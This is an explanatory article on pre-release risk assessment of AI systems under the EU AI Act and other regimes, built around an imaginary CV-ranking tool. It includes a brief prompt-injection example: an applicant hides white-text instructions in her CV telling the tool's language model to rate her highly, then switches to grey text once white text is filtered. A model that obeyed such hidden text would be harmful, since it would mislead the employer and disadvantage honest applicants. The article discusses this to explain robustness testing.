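# Risk assessment of AI systems before release: vulnerabilities, safety and fairness

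## What is a risk assessment before release?

A risk assessment of an AI system is an organised attempt to find what harm the system could do, estimate how likely and severe that harm is, and judge whether it is acceptable. A pre-release assessment takes place before the developer sells the system or an organisation starts to use it, when changing the design is still fairly cheap and the system has not yet hurt anyone. Assessors check whether outsiders can attack the system, whether it can cause harm without an attacker, and whether it treats groups of people fairly.

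### An example: ranking job applicants

For example, a software firm might sell an employer a tool for ranking job applicants. The employer receives 10,000 applications a year, more than its recruiters can read carefully. The tool compares each CV with the job description and with records of past hiring, then ranks the applicants. The recruiters still decide whom to invite, but they start at the top of the list and seldom reach the bottom.

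The firm and the employer are imaginary. The tool closely resembles the first example in the European Commission's *Employment*, an online guide to which workplace systems count as high-risk. High-risk is a legal category for systems subject to the main requirements of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. Leaving the final choice to a human does not exempt the tool from this category. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a law firm's summary, a system can still be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance.

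An applicant could attack the tool by hiding an instruction to rate her as an excellent match in her CV, using white text on a white background. Recruiters cannot see the instruction, but the language model inside the tool reads it. Article 15 of the Act (European Commission online edition) requires high-risk systems to withstand such attacks, including inputs designed to make the model err.

A safety failure can happen without an attacker. Suppose the component that turns files into text drops the second page of some scanned CVs. A qualified welder whose certificates are on page two falls to the bottom of the list. Another welder, whose second page would have shown that his certificate has expired, may rise to the top and get a job he cannot do safely.

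The fairness failure comes from the hiring records. Most of the people the employer hired for technical jobs were men, and the tool learned from those decisions to rank women below men with the same qualifications. The Commission's guide lists this outcome for its own example, along with the low ranking of candidates with disabilities.

### Hazard, harm and risk

The vocabulary of risk assessment comes largely from product safety. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, wrote *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, for people who draft safety standards. It defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm, a *hazardous event* as an event that can cause harm, and *risk* as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Article 3 of the AI Act (European Commission edition) defines risk in almost the same words.

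In the example, the file reader that drops pages is a hazard. The hazardous event is the ranking of a particular applicant on half a CV, and the harm is that she misses an interview. To estimate the risk, one needs the probability of harm, which ISO/IEC split into three elements: exposure to the hazard, occurrence of the event, and the chance to avoid or limit the harm. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 CVs are scans (exposure), the reader drops a page in a quarter of them (occurrence), and recruiters notice and correct half of those cases (avoidance). Then 400 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 50 applicants a year end up with a rank based on an incomplete CV. If one in ten of them would otherwise have had an interview, five people miss an interview each year because of the fault. The same fault would harm nobody at an employer that accepts only web forms, so a risk assessment has to estimate the risk from each hazard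 as well as list the hazards.

The figure of five is an expected value, the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. *Definitions and Terminology* traces this notion of risk to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre. Guide 51 and the AI Act describe risk more loosely as a "combination" of probability and severity. There is some reason for this, since five lost interviews and one injured welder have no common unit. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that risk can also mean variability under uncertainty in economics and uncertainty about returns in finance.

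The definition of harm has widened over time. The first edition of the ISO/IEC guide, in 1990, limited harm to physical injury and damage to health or property. The 2014 edition added damage to the environment. Neither edition covers rights, so a tool that ranked every woman last would cause harm under these definitions only if it also damaged, for example, someone's health. The AI Act covers health, safety and fundamental rights. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) treats harm as the concept that has to connect these qualitative legal values with a formula that looks quantitative. The connection is awkward because there is no agreed scale for the severity of discrimination.

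*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after protective measures. Suppose the firm adds a check that sends any suspiciously short CV to a human reader, and the check catches 40 of the 50 cases. The remaining ten lead to about one lost interview a year. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, distinguishes residual risk from *inherent risk*, the potential for harm before the assessor gives any credit for protective measures. Under this framework, a measure gets credit only if someone has tested it, and the assessor must record the remaining risk as an upper bound or state that there is no estimate, never entering zero by default. Recording inherent and residual risk separately also lets the firm see what level of risk it would return to if a later update removed the short-CV check.

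All these estimates depend on how people use the tool. The *intended purpose* is the use the provider gives for the system in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is any other use the provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It need not be malicious. For example, a provider could foresee that a busy recruiter might read only the first fifty applications, even if the instructions say to look at every one.

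### Models and systems, providers and deployers

The language model is only one part of the ranking tool, which also includes the file reader, the formula that turns the model's output into a rank, and the screen on which recruiters see the list. Under Recital 97 of the Act, in the collection *AI Act Documents*, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. By the same reasoning, the European Commission expects that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence, will usually count as a system because it usually has some form of interface.

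The distinction affects what an assessment can find. An assessor who examined only the language model would miss the dropped pages, because the fault lies in another component. The distinction also affects who has to do the work. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the AI Act and similar frameworks try to give model providers and system providers different obligations, but that the definitions they rely on to do this fit today's large language models poorly.

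A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. The software firm is therefore the provider and the employer is the deployer. If the firm licenses its language model from a large AI developer, that developer is also the provider of a *general-purpose AI model*, which can perform many different tasks and which others can build into many systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the amendments of July 2026 did not change any of these definitions.

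The provider and the deployer could have worked out the five lost interviews only by pooling what they know. The provider can measure how often its file reader drops a page, but only the employer, as deployer, knows that 400 of its applicants send scans and how far down the list its recruiters read.

### Two meanings of "vulnerability"

In security work, a vulnerability is a technical weakness that an attacker can use to change a system's behaviour or extract information from it. The term "system vulnerabilities" in Article 15 of the Act has this meaning. For example, the tool has a vulnerability because it follows instructions written in white text on a white page.

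The other sense of "vulnerability" applies to people. ISO/IEC define a vulnerable consumer as someone at greater risk of harm because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. Article 9 of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires providers of high-risk systems to consider the likely effect on people under 18 and, where appropriate, on "other vulnerable groups". Below, "vulnerability" always has the technical sense, and "vulnerable groups" means people at greater risk of harm.

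### Four things that are not risk assessments

A test, or evaluation, supplies evidence for a risk assessment, but a result such as "the reader drops a page in 25% of scans" does not by itself settle whether the risk is acceptable. *AI Risk Profiles* (2023), by Sherman and Eisenberg of the company Credo AI, proposed a standard form for disclosing risks. Test results are one section of the form, and whoever fills it in must explain what each result means for the setting in question. A system can also pass every test because it does exactly what its makers wanted, and still do harm; *R-BED* treats this as a separate route to harm with its own evidence. In the example, a tool that accurately predicts the employer's past choices would pass an accuracy test and, for the same reason, rank women low. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued similarly in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and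 Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that AI developers too often equate safety with a system's meeting its intent, when the intent itself can be the source of the harm.

An audit is a check by someone other than the developer, and it can cover the system, the company's procedures or the risk assessment itself. Sherman and Eisenberg wrote profiles of five well-known AI products from public information alone. They thought that this avoided one bias of self-assessment, the omission of facts that embarrass the developer, but they conceded that developers know more about how their own system might fail. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) reviews audit schemes, including a proposal by Falco and colleagues for independent audits that combine assessment in advance with records that an auditor can trace afterwards.

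An impact assessment covers a system's effects on people in one setting. Article 27 of the Act (European Commission edition) requires certain deployers to describe how they will use a high-risk system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect "in the specific context", what harm those groups face and what the deployers will do if it occurs. The harm need not be dramatic. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025), a design for software to help with such assessments, lists exclusion from a process and loss of opportunity among the consequences. The duty falls on public bodies, on private companies that provide public services, and on deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. A city council that buys the ranking tool therefore has this duty, while an ordinary private employer that buys it does not.

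Assessments similar to risk assessments sometimes go by other names. For example, Canada's federal government requires an "algorithmic impact assessment," which is close to a risk assessment, for projects that automate decisions about people. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, the questionnaire has 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, and it places each system on one of four levels, with outside peer review at the highest.

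A conformity assessment is a legal procedure for establishing whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. The provider must, among other things, identify, evaluate and reduce risks, so the procedure also covers the risk assessment. Khlaaf describes risk *management*, which is broader still, as an organisation's continuous process for handling all its risks, including the assessment of particular systems.

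Authors differ on what risk assessment includes. Irigoyen and colleagues divide it into identifying risks and analysing them. ISO/IEC add a further step, *risk evaluation*, which means deciding whether the risk exceeds what is tolerable. The wider definition is more useful here, because somebody has to make that judgement before the product ships.

### Where the practice comes from

AI assessment takes its basic procedure from product safety engineering. ISO/IEC ask the assessor to identify the likely users, then the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then each hazard, and then to estimate and evaluate the risk. If the risk is not tolerable, the designer reduces it and the assessor repeats the process. A safer design takes priority, followed by guards and then information for users, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. Article 9 of the AI Act largely follows this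 order. For the dropped pages, the firm should first try to replace the file reader, then add the check for short CVs, and warn the employer about scans only as a last resort.

Security testing contributed the study of attackers. Khlaaf writes that safety work protects the surroundings from the system, while security work protects the system from hostile surroundings. The mathematics also changes, because attackers can adapt to defences. The file reader drops pages at the same rate regardless of what people know about it, but an applicant who learns that the tool now filters out white text may try tiny grey text instead. *R-BED* warns that the probability of an attempted attack depends on the system and its controls, and that results hold only for the version tested and the amount of effort the testers put into attacking it.

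Anti-discrimination law added the comparison between groups. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an employer may not use a hiring test that disproportionately excludes Black applicants unless the test relates to the job, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Fairness measures compare results group by group because an average over all applicants cannot reveal such a pattern. Five lost interviews among 10,000 applications is a small number, but it is more concerning if all five applicants were disabled.

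### How an assessment can end

The firm can release the tool if the residual risk is acceptable under both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Article 9 requires the firm to judge this for each hazard and for the system as a whole, since many small risks can add up to a large one.

Release with limits suits a system that is acceptable in some conditions and not in others. Khlaaf borrows from automated driving the idea of an *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. For example, a car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be unfit for city streets. The firm might sell the ranking tool only for office jobs, only for applications submitted through a web form, and only to employers whose recruiters also read a random sample from the bottom of the list. These limits work only if the deployer keeps to them, so the assessor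 has to judge how likely that is.

Redesign is the natural outcome when a fault has a known fix, as the dropped pages do. The firm then has to reassess the tool, because reducing one risk can create another. For example, a filter that rejects every CV with unusual formatting would stop the white-text attack but might also reject applicants who use special layouts because of a disability.

The remaining outcome is not to release the tool, which is right if the firm cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level, for instance if the tool still ranks women below equally qualified men after every attempt to correct it. The employer can also decide not to use a tool that the firm was willing to sell.

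## What must an assessment cover, and under which laws?

The EU AI Act prescribes much of what the provider of a high-risk system, such as the ranking tool, must examine before release. Article 9 sets out the risk management steps, and Articles 10 to 15 add requirements for data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight and technical quality. These duties apply to recruitment tools from 2 December 2027. Most of the other regimes described below require less or apply to fewer organisations.

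### The steps of Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider to run a *risk management system*, a documented procedure that the provider repeats throughout the product's life. The provider starts by identifying known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, such as equal treatment and the protection of personal data. For the ranking tool, the unqualified welder is a safety risk and the low ranking of women is a risk to equal treatment. Recital 37 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists risks specific to AI: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack, and lack of transparency. A provider could use this list as a first checklist, because the white-text attack, the dropped pages and the low ranking of women each fall under one of its headings.

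The provider then estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, both under intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The estimate of five lost interviews a year is for recruiters who notice and correct half of the faulty rankings. Recruiters who misuse the system by reading only the first fifty applications would notice almost none of them, because the affected CVs tend to fall in the ranking. All 100 applicants whose scans lose a page would then keep a wrong rank, and about ten of them would miss an interview.

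In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the step for identifying risks mentions only intended use, but the step for estimating them also mentions misuse. A risk has to be identified before it can be estimated, so a careful provider will look for misuse from the start.

After estimating the risks, the provider takes measures against them. The order of preference (safer design, then guards, then information) comes from product safety, but the Act adds conditions. The provider has to address only risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. The software firm therefore has to deal with a system that ranks women low, but not with a recruiter who turns women down at interview. The provider also has to consider how the measures affect one another. For example, detailed logs help the firm trace a wrong ranking, but they also store more personal data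 that an attacker could steal. The provider must also consider what knowledge and training it can expect the deployer to have. A warning about scans may be enough for a large personnel department but useless to a restaurant owner who hires twice a year. Once the measures are in place, the provider judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, for which the Act sets no figure.

The provider can test the system at any time during development and must test it before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance. Suppose the provider wants to be 95% sure that its file reader drops a page in at most 1% of scans. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 scans in a row without a dropped page would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 clean scans would be just about enough to meet the threshold, while 30 would show very little.

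A provider that fixes its threshold before testing cannot move it after a bad result, but it can still choose a lax one, because the Act requires only that metrics and thresholds be "appropriate to the intended purpose". If it chose 25%, it would have followed the procedure, and an authority would have to argue that 25% is not appropriate for a hiring tool.

The duty to consider minors and other vulnerable groups applies throughout these steps. It matters for the ranking tool if employers use the tool to fill apprenticeships. A sixteen-year-old has had little time to gain work experience, so a tool that rewards it may rank her low. The proposed check for suspiciously short CVs would also flag most applicants her age and could overwhelm the people who review flagged cases.

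A provider that already runs a risk process under other EU law may combine the Article 9 requirements with it. For instance, a bank that builds its own hiring tool does not have to set up a second procedure from scratch.

### What Articles 10 to 15 add

The six articles that follow describe properties the system and its papers must have. In brief:

- Article 10 requires relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing, with as few errors as possible, and a search for biases that could lead to discrimination.
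- Article 11 requires technical documentation, complete before release and kept up to date, from which an authority can judge whether the system complies.
- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that somebody can later trace what it did.
- Article 13 requires instructions for use that give the measured accuracy, the known risks and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups.
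- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand, override and stop the system, and that takes account of their tendency to trust its output too much.
- Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity over the whole life of the system.

When it searches for biases under Article 10, the firm needs to know which applicants are disabled to find out whether the tool ranks them low. But EU data protection law gives such health data special protection, as it does data on ethnic origin, though not data on sex. The Act allows providers to use this specially protected data to find and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be enough. They may not pass it on, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Regulation 2026/1744 moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems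 that are not high-risk. An employer can therefore now use such data to check its own use of the tool, but Article 4a does not oblige it to.

### From legal text to checks

The EU AI Act uses phrases such as "sufficiently representative", which an engineer cannot test directly. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem by breaking the law down into things an assessor can check. They start from eleven requirements. Seven come from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019: human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The Act explicitly requires the other four: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They divide the eleven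 into 48 narrower requirements, with 66 checks in all.

Each check has a type, either *control* or *test*, and at least one target. A control checks whether a safeguard, procedure or document exists, such as a company rule for handing faulty cases to a human. A test measures behaviour, for example by feeding scans to the file reader and counting the lost pages. The possible targets are the data, the model, the organisation's processes and the final product as people use it.

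The fairness requirement has five checks. Applied to the ranking tool, they might look like this:

| Check | Type | Target | What the assessor would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias detection | Test | Data, processes | Count how many women, older people and disabled people appear in the hiring records |
| Sampling | Control | Data, processes | Confirm that the firm chose its training records so that each group has enough of them |
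| Fairness metrics for protected groups | Test | Data, model, processes | Compare the share of women and the share of men whom the tool places in the top fifty |
| Accessibility | Control | Final product | Confirm that a blind recruiter can use the ranking screen with a screen reader |
| Participation | Control | Final product, processes | Confirm that job seekers, including disabled ones, had a say in design and testing |

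The table makes the work concrete and covers much that an assessor who looks only at the model would miss. However, the checks mostly establish that the firm did something, and they set no standard for the result. In the third check, the assessor verifies that the firm applies fairness metrics across protected groups. A firm that found that 20% of men and 5% of women reached the top fifty could still pass this check as written, because it had applied a metric.

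Of the scheme's 66 checks, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests. Only one check covers resistance to attack, and it concerns whether anyone carries out adversarial testing. Nine checks cover risk management. Several of these concern whether the system counts as high-risk, and none covers whether the residual risk is acceptable. Buscemi and colleagues present the scheme as a shared reference that others can extend and call it neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, so these are gaps to fill rather than mistakes. Still, a provider that completed all 66 checks would not yet have done what Article 9 requires.

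The scheme's one worked case is an intrusion detector for vehicles at the Swedish manufacturer Scania. The bias check covered whether the data represented different kinds of cyberattack evenly, which has little to do with discrimination between people. Several entries describe what the company should do later. The case is a useful model of how to fill in the scheme, but it gives little evidence that the scheme finds faults.

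A narrower scheme can go into more detail. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a toolkit for one kind of product, a hiring tool built on somebody else's language model. The toolkit turns Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and its list of required documents into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Developers answer the questions with evidence, and a compliance team decides whether each item is satisfied.

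The question for the first step of Article 9 is which known risks to health, safety or fundamental rights may arise when the system is used as intended. As evidence, Punzi and colleagues suggest comparing scores across demographic or language groups and running trials with simulated applicants of varied backgrounds. A question under Article 10 is whether the system extracts text from unstructured documents and, if so, how. That question would prompt the software firm to check its file reader, which a general question about data quality might not. Punzi and colleagues leave empirical evaluation of the toolkit to later work, so it is unclear how many faults the 488 questions uncover or how long they take to answer.

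The toolkit also exposed a problem that no checklist can solve, which is that the firm selling the hiring tool is responsible for its compliance, but the language model's developer holds some of the evidence. Under the Act, the developer has to give its customers a fairly general description of the model. The fuller documentation, which includes the training methods and the reasons for design choices, is for the authorities. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the two companies on information and technical access, but a small software firm has little bargaining power against a large AI developer. If the firm cannot learn what the model's training data contained, it has to test the model from outside, for instance by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.

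### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The provider assesses the tool for all the customers it expects. Article 27 also requires an assessment by certain deployers, who know their own applicants and procedures. This *fundamental rights impact assessment* has six parts. A city council that buys the ranking tool might complete them as follows.

The council describes the process in which it will use the tool, such as selecting candidates for office jobs, and how long and how often it will use it, such as for forty vacancies a year for three years. It names the groups likely to be affected, including older applicants, who may send more scanned CVs. It then describes the specific harms to these groups, drawing on the provider's instructions. If the provider discloses in them that the tool sometimes drops pages, the council can estimate how many of its own applicants this would affect. The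 council also describes who will oversee the tool and what the council will do if the harm occurs, including how an applicant can complain.

The council must finish the assessment before it first uses the tool, and update it when circumstances change. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, either its own or the provider's. It then notifies the *market surveillance authority*, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. Article 27 does not require the council to wait for permission.

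A private employer usually does not have to carry out such an assessment, because for most systems the duty applies only to deployers that are public bodies or provide public services. Those deployers must carry one out for all the uses that the Act lists as high-risk except critical infrastructure. The duty applies to every deployer, including ordinary banks and insurers, in only two cases: scoring people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. A rejected job applicant loses as much at a private company as at the council, so it is hard to justify treating the two employers differently based on the size of the harm.

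The private employer still has duties under Article 26. It must tell applicants that it uses the tool, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the tool's operation, and keep its logs for at least six months. It will often also have to carry out a *data protection impact assessment*, an older requirement under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that covers the risks of processing personal data.

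A council will often have to carry out both assessments, and the 2026 amendment addresses their overlap. The original Article 27 said that the fundamental rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection one. The new version lets the deployer refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in, and the AI Office's template must allow this. The amendment did not change who must carry out the fundamental rights assessment or what it must contain. The council can reuse its description of the data and of many of the risks, but it will probably have to write new sections on human oversight and complaints.

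### What other regimes require before use

Laws and frameworks elsewhere differ most in whom they bind and in whether anyone can stop a release. The table compares five of them with the EU Act.

| Regime | Whom it binds | What it requires before use | Can anyone block release? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, public and private | Risk management, tests and a conformity assessment; an impact assessment by some deployers | Yes: no sale without a conformity assessment | Applies to recruitment tools from 2 December 2027 |
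| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Tests and an impact assessment for high-impact AI | The agency itself must stop a non-compliant use, unless it grants a waiver | Issued April 2025, with a year to comply |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody | Nothing compulsory | No | Version 1.0 published January 2023 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI businesses, public and private | A check on whether the system is high-impact, and risk management if it is | No prior approval; the ministry can order a violator to stop | Took effect 22 January 2026 |
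| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | A scored questionnaire, with duties that rise with the score | The Treasury Board can suspend a project | In use since 2019 |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Developers and deployers that do business in the state | Documentation for deployers and notice to consumers | No; the attorney general can act afterwards | Duties start 1 January 2027 |

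In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced memorandum M-24-10, which Irigoyen and colleagues describe, with M-25-21. The new memorandum covers US federal agencies' use of *high-impact* AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and write an impact assessment before using it. The agency must stop using a system that does not meet the minimum practices, but its own chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The memorandum does not bind private employers.

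NIST, the US standards institute, wrote its framework for voluntary use by any organisation. The framework has four functions: *govern* (assign responsibility), *map* (describe the context and the people concerned), *measure* (apply metrics) and *manage* (treat the risks). Under *manage*, the organisation decides whether development or deployment should go ahead. The EU Act makes the same judgement a legal requirement.

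South Korea's law is closer to the EU's, and it counts hiring among its high-impact uses. A business has to work out in advance whether its system is high-impact and may ask the science ministry to confirm this. If it is, the business needs a risk management plan, human oversight and records of its safety measures. It should also make an effort to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, though this is weaker than a duty. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

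Canada's questionnaire binds only the federal government. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, a department must complete it before a project goes live. A system at the lowest of its four levels needs only basic documentation, while one at the highest also needs plain-language explanations and a human who can override it. Departments publish the results, so outsiders can see how each department rated its own system.

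Colorado has moved away from requiring assessment before use. Its 2024 AI law required impact assessments and broad risk management, which businesses criticised, as the law firm Lathrop GPM recounts. That law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that drops the category of high-risk systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people, in areas such as employment, housing and credit.

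The ranking tool would fall under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which names ranking as one way to influence a decision and counts job applicants who live in Colorado as consumers. The developer has to tell deployers about intended uses, categories of training data, and known limitations and risks. But the law requires neither of them to run a test or an impact assessment before use. A developer that has never tested its file reader doesn't know of any dropped pages and has nothing to disclose about them, so the law may give developers an incentive not to test.

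The law's start date of 1 January 2027 looks fairly firm. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay the law, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave that date on 20 November. California's rules on automated decisions start the same day. The detailed rules are less settled. The attorney general's department published a draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the final version would arrive only shortly before companies had to follow it. Crenshaw also considered the department's offer to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations" too vague to plan around.

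Enforcement is also fairly lenient. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), says that until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if a fix seems possible.

Most of the protection in Colorado therefore comes after the decision. Suppose the tool drops the second page of a qualified welder's CV and the employer rejects her. The employer must explain in plain language within 30 days what part the tool played. She can then ask for corrections to her data and for a review by a trained person who looks at the original evidence and does not simply defer to the ranking. The employer has to provide this review only as far as it is "commercially reasonable". A reviewer who opens her full CV would probably see the certificates, but other applicants with missing pages would get the same help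 only if they asked for it. Testing the file reader before release could have protected them all.

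## How is a risk rated, and when is it low enough?

Assessors usually rate a risk by calculating its expected harm or placing it in a matrix. Neither method determines how much risk is acceptable. The provider of a high-risk system has to choose that level and then needs enough evidence that the system stays below it.

### Expected harm

The five lost interviews a year are an expected harm, the sum of probability times severity, with each lost interview counted as one unit of severity. The probability depends on what counts as an event. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall point out that a harm can be improbable in any one interaction and very probable over a year. With five lost interviews per 10,000 applications, the chance that a given applicant wrongly loses an interview is 0.05%, but the chance that at least one applicant does during the year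 is 1 − 0.9995^10,000, or more than 99%. A firm that wants its tool to look safe could quote only the first figure. Gasiola and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the probability under several interpretations.

Expected harm can also make rare disasters look minor. Suppose that once in 20 years the tool helps an unqualified welder into a job and somebody dies as a result. If the firm counts a death as equal to 50 lost interviews, the expected harm is 50/20 = 2.5 units a year, half that of the dropped pages. At 1,000 lost interviews, it is 1,000/20 = 50 units a year, ten times that of the dropped pages. The ranking of the two risks therefore depends on how many lost interviews a death equals, and nobody has a good source for that number.

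### Risk matrices

A risk matrix seems to avoid the exchange rate. The assessor puts each risk into a category of frequency and a category of severity, then reads the rating from a table. The software firm might use this one:

| Frequency | Minor harm (a late reply) | Serious harm (a lost interview) | Grave harm (an injury or death) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 times a year | Medium | High | High |
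| 1 to 10 times a year | Low | Medium | High |
| Less than once a year | Low | Low | Medium |

The dropped pages and the unqualified welder are both rated medium. The table still contains an exchange rate, because whoever filled it in decided that these two combinations deserve the same rating.

The categories are also coarse. The check for short CVs cuts the lost interviews from five a year to one, but the rating stays at medium. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

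Matrices can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated with a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the highest frequency rating, but the severity of the small spill is rated negligible, so the weekly leak gets the higher overall rating. The small spills add up to 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, more than five times as much as the weekly leak.

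Cox also found that matrices can do worse than chance when frequent harms tend to be mild and severe harms rare. Suppose a two-by-two matrix scores probability and severity from 0 to 1, with the line between low and high at 0.5. A risk that is low on both scales rates as low, and a risk that is high on only one rates as medium. Suppose also that each risk's probability and severity add up to 0.75. A risk with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 has an expected harm of 0.14 and rates as low, while one with probability 0.6 and severity 0.15 has an expected harm of 0.09 and rates as medium. Every risk rated medium has a lower expected harm than every risk rated low, so a firm would do better to pick the worse of two differently rated risks by tossing a coin.

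Some organisations number the categories of severity and probability and multiply the two numbers. Krisper objects that this multiplication has no meaning because the categories form an *ordinal scale*, which gives an order but no distances. The choice of numbers can change which risk ranks higher. If the categories are numbered from 1 to 5, a risk of very high severity and very low probability scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a risk that is low on both scales scores 2 × 2 = 4. If the same categories are numbered from 0 to 4, the first risk scores 4 × 0 = 0 and the second scores 1 × 1 = 1, so the potentially catastrophic risk ranks at the bottom.

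Wall (2011), in *The Trouble with Risk Matrices*, rejects the usual defence that matrices are the only option when data are scarce. The categories, Wall argues, rest on subjective judgements whose validity is itself doubtful. Krisper would use ranges instead. Suppose the firm knows only that the employer receives 300 to 500 scans a year, that 15% to 35% of them lose a page, that recruiters miss between a quarter and three quarters of the wrong rankings, and that one in ten of the missed cases leads to a lost interview. Applicants would then lose between about 1 and 13 interviews a year. A computer can draw thousands of combinations from these ranges and calculate how often the loss exceeds any given level. The recruiters' miss rate has the proportionally widest range, so the firm would learn most by measuring it.

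Estimating ranges takes work, though, and a new product may have fifty possible faults. Læssøe, a risk specialist who has often criticised matrices, accepts them for new risks that nobody has yet analysed. *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page from the UK Ministry of Defence, lists a quick view of the most significant issues as one of the advantages of matrices. A matrix is a reasonable way to decide which faults to study first, but a poor basis for deciding on release, because by then the firm should have data that a matrix would leave out.

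### Why harm to rights resists scoring

A firm can count lost interviews, but it is harder to say how severe the harm is when a tool ranks women below equally qualified men. Gasiola and colleagues give several reasons why such harm is hard to measure. Some of it is intangible. For example, a person whose data leaks may suffer mainly from the fear of later misuse. Severity also depends on whose view one takes, since a possession can be worth more to its owner than its market price. The effects may also reach very large numbers of people, far from the original decision.

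There is also no common unit for measuring different kinds of harm. Money works for damage to property but not for freedom of expression or the rule of law. In its 2021 impact assessment for the proposed AI Act, the European Commission stated that it could not quantify the effect on fundamental rights, at least in money. Courts do sometimes award money for violations of rights. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to a non-EU country. But that award compensated one person after the event, and it would be odd to treat it as a price at which a company may plan to violate the same right.

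Gasiola and colleagues suggest comparing the harms done to different rights without putting a monetary value on them. When a court puts data protection above a company's freedom to do business, it ranks the two for that case, and many such decisions together could support a rough scale of severity. This scale would be ordinal, so Krisper's objection to multiplication applies to it as well.

In a *severity-first* approach, the assessor first asks whether the harm is severe enough to matter and only then estimates its probability, instead of multiplying the two. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the AI Act already works roughly like this. For example, the Act bans the police from using live biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, however small the chance of harm in a given case. Gasiola and colleagues would also weigh the harm against the system's purpose, except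 when the harm affects the core of a right, which no purpose can outweigh. This approach keeps a low probability from hiding a severe harm, but somebody still has to set the threshold for severity.

### What "acceptable" means in Article 9

Article 9's wording, that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", is a compromise. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compared the drafts while the Act was being negotiated. The Commission wanted providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Parliament preferred "as far as technically feasible" and wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant. The final law, in Osborne Clarke's text, keeps "technically feasible" but drops "reasonably judged". The reference to experts and stakeholders moved to Recital 65, part of the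 Act's explanatory preamble.

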